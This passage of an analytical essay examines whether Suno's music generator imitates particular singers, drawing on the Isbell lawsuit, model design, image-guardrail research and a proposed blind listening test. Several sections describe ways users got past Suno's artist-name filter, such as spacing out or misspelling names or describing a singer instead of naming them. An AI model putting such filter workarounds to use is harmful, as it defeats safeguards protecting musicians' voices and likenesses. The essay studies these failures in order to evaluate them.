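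Lyrics like these are evidence against the claim that names never reach the music model. Colón's name ended up in the lyrics, so the filter had not removed it everywhere. In version 5.5, the song made from Common's legal name repeated "Lonnie Rashid Lynn" and had the line "Three names, one man". The music model has to receive the lyrics to sing them, so if the plaintiffs report these songs accurately, it received the names, at least as words to pronounce.

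The names may not have affected the sound. A model can use the lyrics only as words to sing and the tags to set the style, in which case Colón's name would have no more influence on the music than any other word in the song. Suno could therefore defend a narrower version of its claim, that musicians' names do not reach the model as style instructions.

Even the narrower claim leaves room for detailed descriptions. The one that accompanied the Buddy Guy song specifies electric Chicago blues at around 74 beats per minute, overdriven guitar, a "conversational and raw" male voice, and phrases that pass back and forth between the voice and the lead guitar. If a language model wrote this from his name and sent it to the music model as instructions, Suno could truthfully say that the music model never received his name. Yet the instructions would describe Buddy Guy's music much more specifically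 than three genre tags describe Duran Duran's. If the software wrote the description afterwards, as a caption for the finished song, it doesn't show what the music model received.

The best evidence would be a record of the exact text that the music model received for each prompt, which Suno may have to disclose if the case goes forward. Outsiders could run a rougher test by making a few hundred songs with the prompt "taylor swift" and a few hundred more with the four tags that Suno substitutes for her name, then comparing the vocals in both sets with Swift's own. If the songs made from her name were no closer to her voice, the name would probably be adding nothing to the tags. If they were consistently closer, the model would be receiving more than the tags.

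## What the model can imitate without a name

Even if that comparison showed that Taylor Swift's name had no effect beyond that of the tags, some of the songs might still sound like her, because the music model could have learned her voice from recordings without any text that identified her. Suno's second claim is that it kept artists' names out of the training metadata. If so, a name that got past the filter should have little effect on the model's output, but the model might still be able to imitate the singer, depending on how it learns.

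### How a music model works

A digital recording is a list of numbers that track air pressure, up to 48,000 for each second of sound. At that rate, a four-minute song contains about 11.5 million numbers, too many for a model to predict one at a time, so developers first train a codec, a network that compresses sound and restores it. The *Class Action Complaint* describes a codec that cuts 48,000 steps a second to 150, which would leave 36,000 steps for the whole song.

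The codec has an encoder, which turns each short stretch of sound into a vector, and a quantizer, which replaces the vector with a token from a fixed set. The plaintiffs explain the quantizer with salt spilled on a chessboard. Naming one of the 64 squares gives a grain's rough location. If each square contains a smaller chessboard, naming a square on that board locates the grain more precisely. Four levels of boards distinguish 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, positions. In music, the first board captures the broad outline of the sound, such as the instruments, and later boards add finer detail, including the subtler qualities of a voice. A decoder turns the tokens back into sound.

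The developer trains the codec without text, by running millions of recordings through it and adjusting its weights until the restored sound matches the original.

A second network, called a transformer, learns which tokens tend to follow which. During training it receives the tokens of a recording along with some text, such as the lyrics and a description of the style. Its weights change so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. If x is the text and a₁, a₂ and so on are the song's tokens, the model gives the whole song this probability:

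P(song | x) = P(a₁ | x) × P(a₂ | a₁, x) × P(a₃ | a₁, a₂, x) × …

Each term is the probability of one token, given the text and all the tokens before it. To make a new song, the system draws a first token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until the end. The decoder then turns the tokens into audio. Engineers call a model that works this way autoregressive.

Suno has not published its design, so the plaintiffs based this account on published systems such as the codec EnCodec. Shulman confirmed parts of it in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*. He said that Suno models raw sound and that its early breakthrough was an efficient way to compress audio. He also said that Suno chose autoregression over diffusion, a method that starts from noise and refines it in steps. Diffusion gave Suno's competitors crisper audio, but Suno wanted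 full songs. Shulman did not mention tokens, so the plaintiffs' claim about them remains an inference, though a likely one.

He also explained that, for a prompt requesting an upbeat 1990s hip-hop track about a road trip, language models write the lyrics and the system expands "'90s hip hop" into a fuller set of style cues. The music model receives both. This makes it more plausible that Jon Langford's punk-flavoured country came from a hidden conversion of the name into a description.

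### What Suno used as training text

The plaintiffs infer, mainly from how the system responds to performers' names, that Suno paired recordings with those names. A hidden conversion of the names could also explain the responses. The plaintiffs suggest that the training text came either from scraped metadata or from a separate AI model that writes descriptions of audio.

The leaked source code gives a more direct view of the training data. According to 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*, the code appears to date from 2023 and 2024. Comments in one file list nine datasets totaling about 382,000 hours of audio. The largest, "ytm_tagged", holds 152,162 hours. Its name suggests tagged recordings from YouTube Music, but the published reports do not describe the tags, which could be genres, performers or both.

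According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals*, Suno's spokesperson said that the company had trained its models on public music files "and related metadata", and that the hacker had obtained mainly outdated code. The leak is therefore good evidence that Suno collected text along with recordings, but it neither confirms nor refutes the company's claim that it "intentionally" leaves out artists' names. YouTube Music organises its catalogue by artist, so Suno's software could probably have collected the names easily, which is consistent with the company choosing to leave them out.

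Suno was making a similar claim two years before Isbell sued. A note beside its style box told users that the models "do not recognize artists' names but do understand genres and vibes", according to *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same researchers' study of songs from 2024.

Names could also have reached the model through lyrics, which the claim does not cover. Genius, one of the sources in the leaked code, is a lyrics website that often puts performers' names in the headings above their verses. If Suno kept those headings, the model would have processed some names alongside the matching voices, even though Suno never used names as a category of metadata. Some users seem to have hoped that the model would respond to names in lyrics. Casini and colleagues found bracketed instructions such as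 "verse 2: kanye west" in users' lyrics, but did not test whether they worked.

Some singers also put their names in the music. Jason Derulo is known for singing his own name at the start of his songs, and 404 Media reported in 2024 that Suno had produced a song called "Jason Derulo" with an imitation of him doing so. A model trained on enough of his recordings could learn to connect the sung name with his voice, even without a performer's name in the metadata. Suno could have removed such names from the lyrics, but it has not said so in its statements about metadata. The training text would show whether it did, and the plaintiffs could ask for that text if the case proceeds.

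### How a model learns a voice without a name

One of the best reasons to think that leaving out names does not prevent a model from learning voices comes from Shulman's interview with Sequoia Capital, in which he said that "the models don't know that there's vocals and instruments". Suno avoided giving them such musical knowledge because a model given the rule that music has 12 notes would only produce those 12. The models still learned to generate vocals, guitars and drums from sound alone, and they could learn the differences between singers in the same way.

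A music model can learn to distinguish voices without singers' names because it is trained to predict how recordings continue. Suppose a model in training has processed the first verse of a Tom Waits recording and must predict the second. It will predict much better if it continues the growl from the first verse than if it treats a growl and a choirboy's soprano as equally likely. Over millions of recordings, training therefore favours weights that capture how voices differ and keep each one steady through a song. Torres and colleagues also trained singer-recognition models without names, using pairs of segments from the same track.

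The leaked code suggests Suno paid particular attention to voices. Music Business Worldwide reported that the code searched YouTube for a cappella versions of songs, apparently to isolate the vocals. A model would learn voices more easily from recordings without instruments. But Suno may have wanted the recordings for another purpose, such as matching lyrics to singing, and the code may be unrelated to its current models.

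A name is an easy way to ask for a voice that the model has already learned. The plaintiffs argue that Suno could have paired its recordings only with descriptions of the sound, leaving out who performed them. Suno says it did roughly that. Such training would probably have made "Jason Isbell" a useless instruction to the music model, but his recordings would still have shaped the weights. The plaintiffs' complaint about what the weights contain would therefore also apply to the design they recommend.

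The *Class Action Complaint* goes too far in asserting that the codec's tokens can express whatever is in the training set and nothing else. Paying users can record their own voices for Suno to use in songs, and most of those voices were presumably not in the training set. Codecs learn general features of sound that they can combine in new ways. A model could therefore produce a voice close to a singer's by combining features of other people's voices, so a resemblance alone doesn't prove that Suno trained on that singer.

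### How a description can lead to one singer

A model that has learned a singer's voice still needs a prompt that leads it to produce that voice. A description can work without the singer's name if that singer made most of the training recordings that fit it.

Here is an invented example. A model's training data includes 600 recordings by a country singer with a gravelly baritone who was active in the 1970s. As the description becomes more specific, other singers' recordings drop out and his remain:

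| Description | Matching recordings | Recordings by this singer | His share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 100,000 | 600 | 0.6% |
| Country, 1970s | 12,000 | 600 | 5% |
| Country, 1970s, baritone | 3,000 | 600 | 20% |
| Country, 1970s, baritone, gravelly voice | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

Suppose the remaining 400 recordings come from 40 other singers, ten each. If the model's songs follow the proportions in its training data, the full description produces a voice like the first singer's 60% of the time and like each of the others' 1% of the time. If a user gets two songs from the prompt, there is an 84% chance that at least one resembles the first singer (1 − 0.4²). Every tag in the description is ordinary, and the user may never have heard of that singer.

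Many generators also pick likely options more often than those options appear in the training data. One way is to square each probability and rescale the results to add up to 1. In this example, that would raise the singer's share from 60% to about 99%, because 0.6² is 0.36, while the other 40 singers together contribute only 40 × 0.01², or 0.004.

Real models predict one token at a time rather than picking a singer from a list and copying the voice, and the result may blend several voices into one that belongs to nobody. The text in the training data is also imprecise. One person may call a voice "gravelly" while another calls it "husky", and many of the singer's recordings might have no such tag. However, several copies of a hit in the training data would give its singer extra weight.

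Suno also adjusts its models after this training. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that the company collects data on which songs users prefer and uses it to tune the models to their tastes. This could make a familiar voice more or less common depending on whether users like it, so the proportions in the training data don't alone determine how often it appears.

Most singers account for far less than 60% of the recordings in any style. Thousands of men sing Americana with an acoustic guitar, so a short description of Isbell's music would fit many of them, and the model would be unlikely to imitate him in particular. Singers who have an unusual voice or dominate a small genre are the most exposed, even if they aren't famous. A musician who made most of the available recordings in a rare regional style could be easier to imitate from a description than a much better-known country singer.

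### How much information tags can carry

Replacing a name with tags imposes a limit, which we can measure in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one singer from a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

Suppose that the filter replaces a name with four tags from a list of 1,000, and that nothing else about the name gets through. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four different tags, ignoring their order, so the choice can carry at most about 35 bits. The finished song can't contain more information about which name the user typed than the tags do:

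information in the song about the name ≤ information in the tags about the name ≤ log₂(41 billion) ≈ 35 bits

The first step is an example of the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a message can't add information about its source. So if Suno gave two bands the same tags, a listener could not tell from the songs which band's name the user had typed.

The ceiling of 35 bits is well above the 20 needed to identify one singer in a million, so the arithmetic alone does not rule out identification. A company could give every singer a unique set of four tags, like a serial number, but this would work only if the music model had learned which set belonged to which singer.

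Many artists share the same genre tags, so the tags don't identify a single singer. If Taylor Swift's four tags fit 500 of the million singers equally well, they carry only about 11 bits (log₂ of 1,000,000 ÷ 500) of the roughly 20 needed to identify her. The music model never receives the remaining 9 bits, which would distinguish her from the other 499.

Replacing a name with tags limits how precisely a user can target one singer, but not how closely the song can resemble one. In the country example, the tags alone produce a song resembling the dominant singer 60% of the time, and they would do so even if the user had typed the name of one of the 40 others and the filter had replaced it with those tags. Replacing names therefore protects the less prominent singers in a group much better than the dominant one.

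Longer replacements can carry more information about an artist. Udio was also replacing names with tags in 2024, and Casini and colleagues found 703 artists' names that it had replaced. It replaced Taylor Swift's name with 14 tags, including "singer-songwriter", "nocturnal", "lonely" and "2020s". Adele's tags included "female vocalist" and "blue-eyed soul". Fourteen tags from a list of 1,000 could in theory carry about 103 bits of information, but most of Swift's describe a mood she shares with many other songwriters, and none describes the sound of her voice.

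Users who write their own descriptions can specify far more. The 2024 songs contained 35,746 different tags, of which four-fifths appeared only once, often because they were long phrases. Only 1,193 appeared ten times or more. Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so a 200-letter description could carry about 200 bits. Much of that would not help identify a singer, but a well-informed fan would need only a tenth of it. There appears to be a market for such descriptions. The *Class Action Complaint* cites a YouTube creator who sells "Suno-ready" prompts for music resembling a particular act.

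The 35-bit limit also fails if the lyrics depend on the name, because a few verses can carry hundreds of bits. The lyrics of the song made from Common's legal name clearly depended on it, since they repeated the name.

### Evidence from music generators

OpenAI's Jukebox, released in 2020, used a codec and transformers much like those described above. Its developers trained it on 1.2 million songs labeled by artist and genre. A user could choose a label such as Frank Sinatra and get a rough, noisy imitation of his singing. Jukebox is evidence that artist labels work well for requesting a voice, but it doesn't show whether a model trained without them could still imitate singers.

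The record companies that sued Suno and Udio in 2024 came closer to testing this. They wanted to prove that Suno and Udio had trained on their recordings, so they wrote prompts that described famous songs and looked for resemblances in the results. 404 Media reported that one Suno prompt combined "1950s rock and roll", "12 bar blues", "energetic male vocalist" and a few similar phrases. The prompt didn't mention Chuck Berry, but the resulting song had the rhythm of the chorus of "Johnny B. Goode" and the same melodic shape on "go, Johnny, go, go". The record companies counted 29 songs with the style of Berry's recording.

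The main weakness of this evidence is that the record companies also supplied the original lyrics. If Suno trained on the recording along with its words, the lyrics would identify "Johnny B. Goode" at least as clearly as its title. The exhibits are strong evidence that the model had learned the song, but they do not show whether the style description alone would have been enough to reproduce it. They also mostly concern replication of a song's melody and rhythm rather than imitation of a voice.

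Some of the prompts did contain names. One for Suno included "bill haley comets". Another, for Udio, spelled out Mariah Carey's name with spaces and produced what 404 Media considered a near-identical clone of "All I Want for Christmas Is You". A third, also for Udio, named Rob Cavallo, who produced Green Day's "American Idiot", and the result was very similar to that song. The prompt didn't name the band, but a producer's name narrows the possibilities far more than a genre does.

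One of the two exhibits more relevant to voices is a Suno song called "Prancing Queen". The record companies described the style only as "70s pop", and alleged that even a devoted ABBA fan would struggle to tell the vocals from the real band's. If they were right, the song would reach level 4 on the scale of likeness, where listeners mistake the voice for the singer's own. But they did not report a listening test, and "70s pop" fits thousands of singers. The title suggests lyrics based on "Dancing Queen", which would explain why the vocals resembled ABBA's and not the Bee Gees'.

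In the other exhibit, a Suno song opened with the audio signature of the producer CashMoneyAP, although the prompt did not refer to him. This is good evidence that a model can reproduce something personal that nobody requested. But reproducing this signature is easier than imitating a voice, because the producer puts much the same short clip at the start of many recordings, and repetition makes a sound easier to memorise.

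All of these songs date from 2024 or earlier, and Suno has since replaced the models that made its share of them. Lawyers also chose the songs from a larger number of attempts. The examples establish that names were not always necessary in 2024, but they can't show how often a description alone leads to a particular singer's voice.

### Evidence from image generators

Researchers have measured imitation without a name more carefully for pictures. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked image models for 50 popular characters, such as Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. They checked whether each character appeared using another AI model, which was right 82.5% of the time. The main image model they tested drew about 60% of the characters when the prompt named them, and about 48% when a description of about 60 words replaced the name.

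Much shorter prompts also worked. The words "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. To find such words, the researchers had a language model suggest candidates for each character, then ranked them in several ways. The best method counted how often a word appeared with the character's name in the captions of LAION, a large collection of web images. Five of these keywords worked almost as well as the 60-word description, and 20 worked better. Mario is a real example of what the invented country singer illustrates, since few other plumbers appear in video games.

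He and colleagues also tested a control similar to Suno's, in which a language model rewrites the prompt to avoid the character. This cut the number of characters detected from about 30 to 14. A rewritten prompt for Mario dropped the name but kept the red cap, the blue overalls and the bushy moustache. Rewrites that still produced the character contained more keywords associated with it than those that didn't. Suno's three or four genre tags reveal much less than the Mario rewrite, so they should prevent imitation better. The long description that came with the Buddy Guy song is closer to the Mario rewrite, which matters if the music model received it.

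The number fell to about four when the researchers combined the rewriting with a negative prompt, which included the character's name and keywords among the things to avoid. Suno may not be able to do this, because if its music model hasn't learned artists' names, putting a name in a negative prompt can't steer it away from that artist.

They also found that even minor misspellings usually stopped the image models from drawing the character, whereas the plaintiffs got a growling blues singer from Suno with "t o m w a i t s". This fits the idea that a language model, which can easily read spaced-out letters, interprets the prompt before the music model receives it. The evidence is weak because Suno's music model may process text differently from those image models.

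The problem persists in later work. *AMCR* (2025), a proposal for reducing copyright risk in image models, again used Mario to argue that safeguards based on explicit wording miss general prompts. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested 14 widely used models in March 2026 with 1,809 prompts covering 201 characters, celebrities and logos. Two models from Amazon and one from Runway refused nearly every prompt that named a character or celebrity. Across all 14 models, prompts without names were refused only 7–8% of the time and produced something recognisable 27–28% of the time.

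These averages include three models that had no filter at all. The software that judged the pictures was right only about two-thirds of the time in an earlier test, and it counted any recognisable character, person or logo, even if it was not the one described. A language model also wrote the descriptions to fit specific targets, so the rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary users get a likeness by accident.

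Hoag and colleagues found that celebrities, the most relevant comparison for singers, appeared far less often than characters or logos, although the models refused prompts about them less often than prompts about most other subjects. Popular subjects of all kinds appeared about 1.7 times as often as less popular ones. A few words can describe Mario's outfit, but it is hard to describe a face precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones. Voices are probably at least as hard to describe, since most people have few words for them. The rates for cartoon characters therefore probably overstate how well a description can get a model to imitate a singer, especially a little-known one.

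The image research also doesn't fully test Suno's second claim, because the researchers removed names from the prompts but not from the training captions. "Plumber" might produce Mario partly because both words appeared in the same captions. A model trained without names would lose that link, though it could still connect "plumber" directly with the pictures. The clearest test would be to train two music models on the same recordings, one with artists' names and one without, and give both the same descriptions. If both models produced voices equally close to particular singers, leaving out the names would have done little except make them useless as prompts.

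Likenesses can also enter training data indirectly. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) includes pictures of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and other characters generated by an image model trained only on Creative Commons photographs, which their owners had licensed for reuse. The prompts named the characters, so these examples don't show whether descriptions would also work. But the model had to learn the characters' appearance from somewhere, perhaps from photographs of fans in costume. Tribute acts and soundalikes could play the same role in music, so a model that Suno retrains on licensed recordings could still learn something close to the voice of a singer who never agreed to a licence.

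## What the tests by reporters and musicians show

Outsiders cannot retrain Suno's model or read its training text, so their most direct check on Suno's third claim, that the system does not imitate particular artists, is to type requests and listen to the songs. Reporters, musicians and lawyers have been doing this since 2024. Most published only one or two songs for each name, and the people who judged the likeness nearly always knew which musician they were listening for.

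### Tests by reporters

The test closest to the Isbell suit came from WTVF, a Nashville television station. In *Nashville musicians fight back as AI music generators face lawsuit*, a reporter typed Isbell's name into Suno, asked for a song in his style and had one within seconds. The reporter did not say which version of the model made the song or whether it sounded like Isbell. The story also includes an interview with Dave Pomeroy, a bass player who leads the Nashville Musicians Association. He would have been a better judge of the likeness than most people, but the reporter did not mention playing him the song.

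WTVF's test is evidence only about the filter. At least once, Suno made a song from a request that included Isbell's name. Suno would also have made a song if it had replaced his name with "Americana", so the result doesn't show how much the song sounded like him.

GZERO Media's *A legal battle awaits AI songwriters* describes a test of Suno's free version in mid-2024, just after the major record companies sued Suno. Suno refused to make a hip-hop song about heartbreak in the style of Lauryn Hill and a folk song in the style of Bon Iver because the requests contained an artist's name. It accepted both when the writer referred to the musicians slightly differently. The writer thought that neither song was any good and that neither sounded anything like the musician, which puts them at level 1 at most. When given Lauryn Hill's name, Udio made a song in which the writer heard something of her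 in the beat and lyrics, though not in the voice, so that song might reach level 2.

This is the most favourable published result for Suno. The names got past the filter and made no difference that the writer could hear, as expected if the model had never learned them. But a crude model might have failed to imitate Lauryn Hill even if it had learned her name, and Suno has replaced that model several times. The result also depends on one person's opinion of two songs.

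heise online's *Suno* describes a more recent practical test, which found Suno's safeguards easy to get round. It concerned the separate checks on uploaded songs and lyrics, however, and not singers' names.

### Songs made from a musician's name

Musicians have tested whether Suno copies their songs more often than whether it imitates the musicians themselves. According to Radio Facts, a member of the duo The American Dollar bought a subscription in September 2024 and asked Suno for songs that sounded like particular tracks by the band. The company suing on the duo's behalf alleges "indisputable similarities" to the originals. The duo's music has no singing to imitate, and the requests named the track as well as the band.

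The Isbell complaint has the largest collection of imitations. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*, the plaintiffs give about 20 examples besides their own. FindLaw says they count resemblances in style, instruments, vocal qualities, history and visual associations. A song can therefore appear in the complaint without anyone claiming that the singing resembles the musician's.

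The table covers ten of the acts. The level is the highest that the plaintiffs' own description would support if it is accurate.

| Name | Model version | What the plaintiffs describe | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Isbell | 5 | Americana with fingerpicked guitar and a clear, twangy male voice | 1 |
| Guy Forsyth | Not stated | Swampy blues-rock with a male singer | 1 |
| Carly Simon | 5 and 5.5 | Soft, confessional 1970s pop | 1 |
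| Mavis Staples | 5 | Gospel-soul with handclaps, organ and a smoky lead voice | 1 |
| Michael Jackson | 5 | 1980s pop-funk, with a glove and the moonwalk in the lyrics | 1 |
| Héctor Lavoe | Not stated | Salsa with a bright, slightly nasal voice | 1 |
| Camper Van Beethoven | 5.5 | Quirky late-1980s rock with touches of accordion and fiddle | 2 |
| Jon Langford | 5 and 5.5 | Punk-country with shouting | 2 |
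| Buddy Guy | 4.5 and 5.5 | Chicago blues, with a voice like Guy's in timbre, register and phrasing | 3 |
| Tom Waits | 4.5 and 5.5 | Blues rock with a gravelly, half-growled voice | 3 |

"Paper Bell" featured in much of the news coverage, but it is one of the weaker examples. Isbell, who grew up in northern Alabama, sings clearly and with a twang, but so do many other men who record Americana.

The Camper Van Beethoven song more plausibly imitates one particular act. Few bands of the late 1980s put fiddle and accordion into jokey alternative rock, so a listener who knew the period might well think of this one. But the plaintiffs mainly compare the song with the band's playful lyrics and overall sound, which is a weaker claim than saying it has David Lowery's voice.

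Jon Langford's name produced punk-country in two successive versions of the model. Chance could explain one such song but doesn't easily explain several.

The Buddy Guy example is the most serious for Suno, because the plaintiffs typed his name in its normal spelling and described the voice in some detail. They compare the version 5.5 song with his recording of "Damn Right, I've Got the Blues". They also say they hear his vocal register in a song from version 4.5, which is free to use. But they offer no measurements of the voice, and no opinion from a listener who hadn't been told whose voice to expect.

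The plaintiffs got past the filter for Tom Waits by altering the spelling of his name. They report "a marked jump in vocal fidelity" between versions 4.5 and 5.5. If they are right, GZERO's 2024 result is weak evidence about the current system. But many blues singers have growled, including Howlin' Wolf and Captain Beefheart, so the song belongs at level 3 only if people who know all of these singers pick Waits.

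One comparison in the complaint is close to a controlled experiment. Common and Chief Keef are both rappers from Chicago, so their names should have produced similar songs if Suno's software had linked them only to "Chicago rapper". Common's legal name produced reflective hip-hop with soul samples, while Chief Keef's produced something sparse and menacing, in the style called drill. The software evidently linked the names to more than a city and a broad genre. But many performers make drill, so this is still level 1. Comparing Chief Keef with another drill rapper would have been more informative.

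The plaintiffs also describe a November 2025 tutorial by one of Suno's paid marketing partners. They say an excerpt in it "sounds identifiably like Justin Bieber", although the partner noted that the likeness faded in places. This would also be level 3, but the prompt described Bieber's tone and phrasing at length, so the example is weaker evidence about what a name can do by itself.

Paying users can save the voice from one song and reuse it. The plaintiffs did this with a song made using the name of The Chicks, and had the saved voice sing jingles of about 20 seconds each for Ford and Popeyes. This shows how an imitation could end up in an advertisement that the musicians never agreed to. However, the jingles do not make the original song any more like The Chicks. The plaintiffs recognise the band in that song mostly by the fiddle and the layered female harmonies.

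### When the filter replaces the name

The salsa song "Baila sin Miedo" bears most directly on Suno's current defence. The filter caught Héctor Lavoe's name in the prompt, but Suno still made the song, supposedly from general style tags. The plaintiffs say they hear Lavoe's own "bright, naturally slightly nasal vocals" in it.

Many salsa singers have a bright, nasal tone, so the tag "salsa" could have produced the voice on its own. If listeners who know the genre picked Lavoe out from other salsa singers, that would be stronger evidence against the filter than any of the songs that got past it, because here the filter had caught his name. It would mean that either the tags alone lead the model to Lavoe's voice or the model receives more than the tags.

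When the plaintiffs altered the spelling of Lavoe's name, Suno made more salsa songs, one of which began with a man yelling "Hector Lavoe". The plaintiffs could check whether the voices in these songs are closer to Lavoe's recordings than the voice in "Baila sin Miedo" is, but the complaint does not make this comparison.

### Songs that borrow a star's imagery

Some of the most striking examples, like "Glovebox Moonwalk", have little to do with sound. For the title of Michael Jackson's hit "Smooth Criminal", Suno produced two songs called "Back Alley Glide" and, on another attempt, a picture of a man walking in a white suit like the one Jackson wore in the video. For Bruno Mars, who had a hit with "24K Magic", it produced a song called "24K Trouble". All of these stay at level 1 on the scale of likeness unless someone shows that the singing or the arrangement is distinctive too.

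News reports made some of the examples sound stronger than they are. Bland (2026), in *Jason Isbell Sues Suno Alleging AI System Is Using Musicians' Identities*, wrote that the "Smooth Criminal" song came with a picture of a white glove, but in the complaint that picture came with the song made from Jackson's name. Bland also wrote that, according to the complaint, typing Taylor Swift's name with altered spelling creates a song with all her characteristics, but the plaintiffs describe a break-up song and a picture of a crown on a table.

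### The Elvis Presley example

On 6 November 2026, Elvis Presley's estate and owners of rights in his music sued Suno in California. The suit covers his name, image and likeness as well as copyright (Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*). It gives a more recent example than the original Isbell complaint, alleging that as late as October, Suno produced an Elvis-like vocal from lyrics containing his name (Costa, 2026, *Elvis Presley Enterprises Sues Suno Over Cloned Voice Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act*). *엘비스 측 “수노 이름 차단은 명백한 허위”…가사에 이름만 넣어도 목소리 복제된다* (송, 2026) reports that the user had to enter only the lyrics. The example may concern version 6, since Axios had reported the launch of Suno's new models on 9 September (*Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026).

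Suno pointed to its restrictions on prompts and to outside screening of uploaded audio and lyrics. Neither would necessarily catch this case, because the name was in the lyrics, and new lyrics that mention Elvis would not match any existing song.

The estate claims a likeness at level 3. Costa quotes the estate's description of Presley's voice as having a "warm velvety resonance" and a technique that shifted within a single song. Warmth does little to identify Presley, since Dean Martin's voice was also warm. The shifts in technique are more distinctive, and a listener could check whether the Suno vocal has them.

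Even a close resemblance would not show why the name had this effect. Unlike Jason Derulo, Presley rarely sang his own name, and most songs with "Elvis" in the lyrics are by other people singing about him. The link could have come from text attached to his recordings. A simpler possibility is that a language model processes the lyrics about Elvis and specifies 1950s rock and roll with a deep, crooning voice, much as a session singer hired to record a jingle about Elvis would probably imitate him without being told to.

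This example is unusually easy to test because the experimenter can change a single word. Someone could make 50 songs from the original lyrics and 50 more with "Alvin" in place of "Elvis", leaving the style box empty both times. If the voice stayed the same, the name would not be the cause. The lyrics might also mention Graceland or blue suede shoes, and those references could be enough to produce the voice.

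### What else could explain the results

A language model's general knowledge probably accounts for most of the titles, lyrics and pictures. The plaintiffs support their Camper Van Beethoven example with a 1988 *New York Times* review that praised the band's whimsy and humour, but software trained only on writing about the band would produce much the same description.

Some of the details suggest that the system tends to reuse certain words and images whichever artist is named. Isbell's name produced "Paper Bell", Taylor Swift's produced "Paper Crown" and "Paper Cup Crown", and the Maria Schneider Orchestra's produced "Paper Kite Suite" and "Paper Swans". None of these musicians has a particular connection with paper, though the bell may come from the last four letters of "Isbell". The pictures also repeat. Jon Langford and The Chicks both got boots, Tom Waits and Chief Keef both got an alley,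 and Ed Calle, Snoop Dogg and Israel Kamakawiwo'ole all got palm trees. GZERO's writer noticed similar repetition in 2024, when the word "echoes" appeared in three of five songs.

A language model's general knowledge can also affect the sound, if the model turns "Tom Waits" into a prompt for a half-growled voice. That would fit Suno's claim about training, but not the claim that the system does not imitate particular artists, because a song that listeners recognise as Waits is an imitation whichever component caused the resemblance.

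Shared genre is a bigger problem for the plaintiffs because it casts doubt on whether a song resembles a particular singer at all. GZERO's writer also asked Suno for a "midwestern emo song" without naming anyone, and thought the result captured the whiny timbre of emo singing well. Fans of a particular emo singer might have heard a resemblance to that singer.

How much a resemblance counts depends on how common the feature is in the genre. Suppose that 90% of songs made from Isbell's name have a clear male voice with a twang, and that 45% of songs made from the tag "Americana" do too. (These numbers are invented.) Hearing such a voice would then only double the odds that his name had made a difference:

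90% ÷ 45% = 2

If 90% of songs made from Tom Waits's name had a half-growled voice, compared with 3% of blues-rock songs in general, a growl would make the odds that a song was made from his name 30 times higher. Calculating the real figure would require making songs from the tags alone, and the plaintiffs don't report any.

The plaintiffs also don't say how many songs resembled nobody, so they may have selected chance likenesses. If each song had a 5% chance of reminding someone of the musician by accident, there would be an 87% chance of at least one such likeness among 40 songs (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). On a service as large as Suno, people can find even very rare likenesses. Axios reported that more than 100 million people have used it. If each of them had made only one song, a likeness that occurs once in a million songs would have occurred about 100 times.

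Selection could account for a single song with a voice like Buddy Guy's, but it cannot easily explain why names and styles match for act after act, and sometimes across versions. Three separate songs generated from Mavis Staples's name had the same title, "Sunday Shoes". It remains uncertain how far Suno's response to a name goes beyond genre.

Finally, the people who judged the songs knew which musicians' names had been entered. People comparing two voices tend to call them the same even without such cues, and some of the songs had the musician's name as their title. The plaintiffs could also search whole careers for a match. They liken the smoky room in Guy Forsyth's picture to a performance he gave in October 2023, though most blues musicians have played in a dim room. They also liken the heart and bus in Less Than Jake's picture to the band's album covers. Nobody had decided in advance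 what would count as a match, so a picture could easily be counted as one.

### A better test

A controlled test could deal with most of these problems at little cost. The experimenters would choose ten singers from one genre, all of the same sex and with similar vocal ranges. For Isbell, that might mean ten men who record Americana. They would write new lyrics that mention nobody, and look up the style tags that Suno substitutes for each singer's name. Then they would make three sets of songs, all with the same lyrics:

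- The first set uses the singer's name and his tags.
- The second uses the tags alone.
- The third uses the tags and an unrelated name, invented for the purpose, to see whether adding any name changes the songs.

Each set would contain 50 songs, five for each singer. Suno usually returns two songs for a prompt, often with the same title and description, so the experimenters would keep only the first of each pair, even if it sounded like no particular singer. They would record any refusals, and if Suno replaced a name, they would still use the resulting song, since the aim is to find out what users get.

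The listeners would be people who have shown they can identify all ten singers from real recordings. They would hear the songs in random order, without titles or pictures, and choose one of the ten singers for each. About 20 people would judge every song, and their most common choice would count as the group's answer. Each singer is the right answer for five songs in a set, so a group that always chose Isbell would score 5 out of 50.

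Random guessing would also give an average of 5. The spread around that average, measured by the standard deviation, would be about 2:

√(50 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 2.1

Scores of 6 or 7 would therefore mean very little. By luck alone, a set would score 10 or more about 2.5% of the time. Suppose that the listeners get 20 right. The probability of doing at least that well by guessing is the sum of the probabilities of 20, 21, 22 and so on up to 50 correct answers:

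P(20 or more) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.000000024

Here k runs from 20 to 50, and C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which k songs the listeners get right. The result is about 1 in 42 million, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

With one song, by contrast, a guess is right 10% of the time. If the experimenters tried ten singers once each, there would be a 65% chance of at least one correct guess (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and that song could look impressive in a complaint. Adding listeners would not help, because a thousand people might agree that one song sounds like Isbell even if the next 49 songs made from his name sound like someone else. One song is also almost useless for estimating how often a likeness occurs, whereas a likeness in 20 out of 50 songs suggests a rate between 28% and 54%.

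A score of 20 rules out guessing, but it doesn't show that the name was responsible. That depends on the other two sets. Here are four possible outcomes, again with invented numbers:

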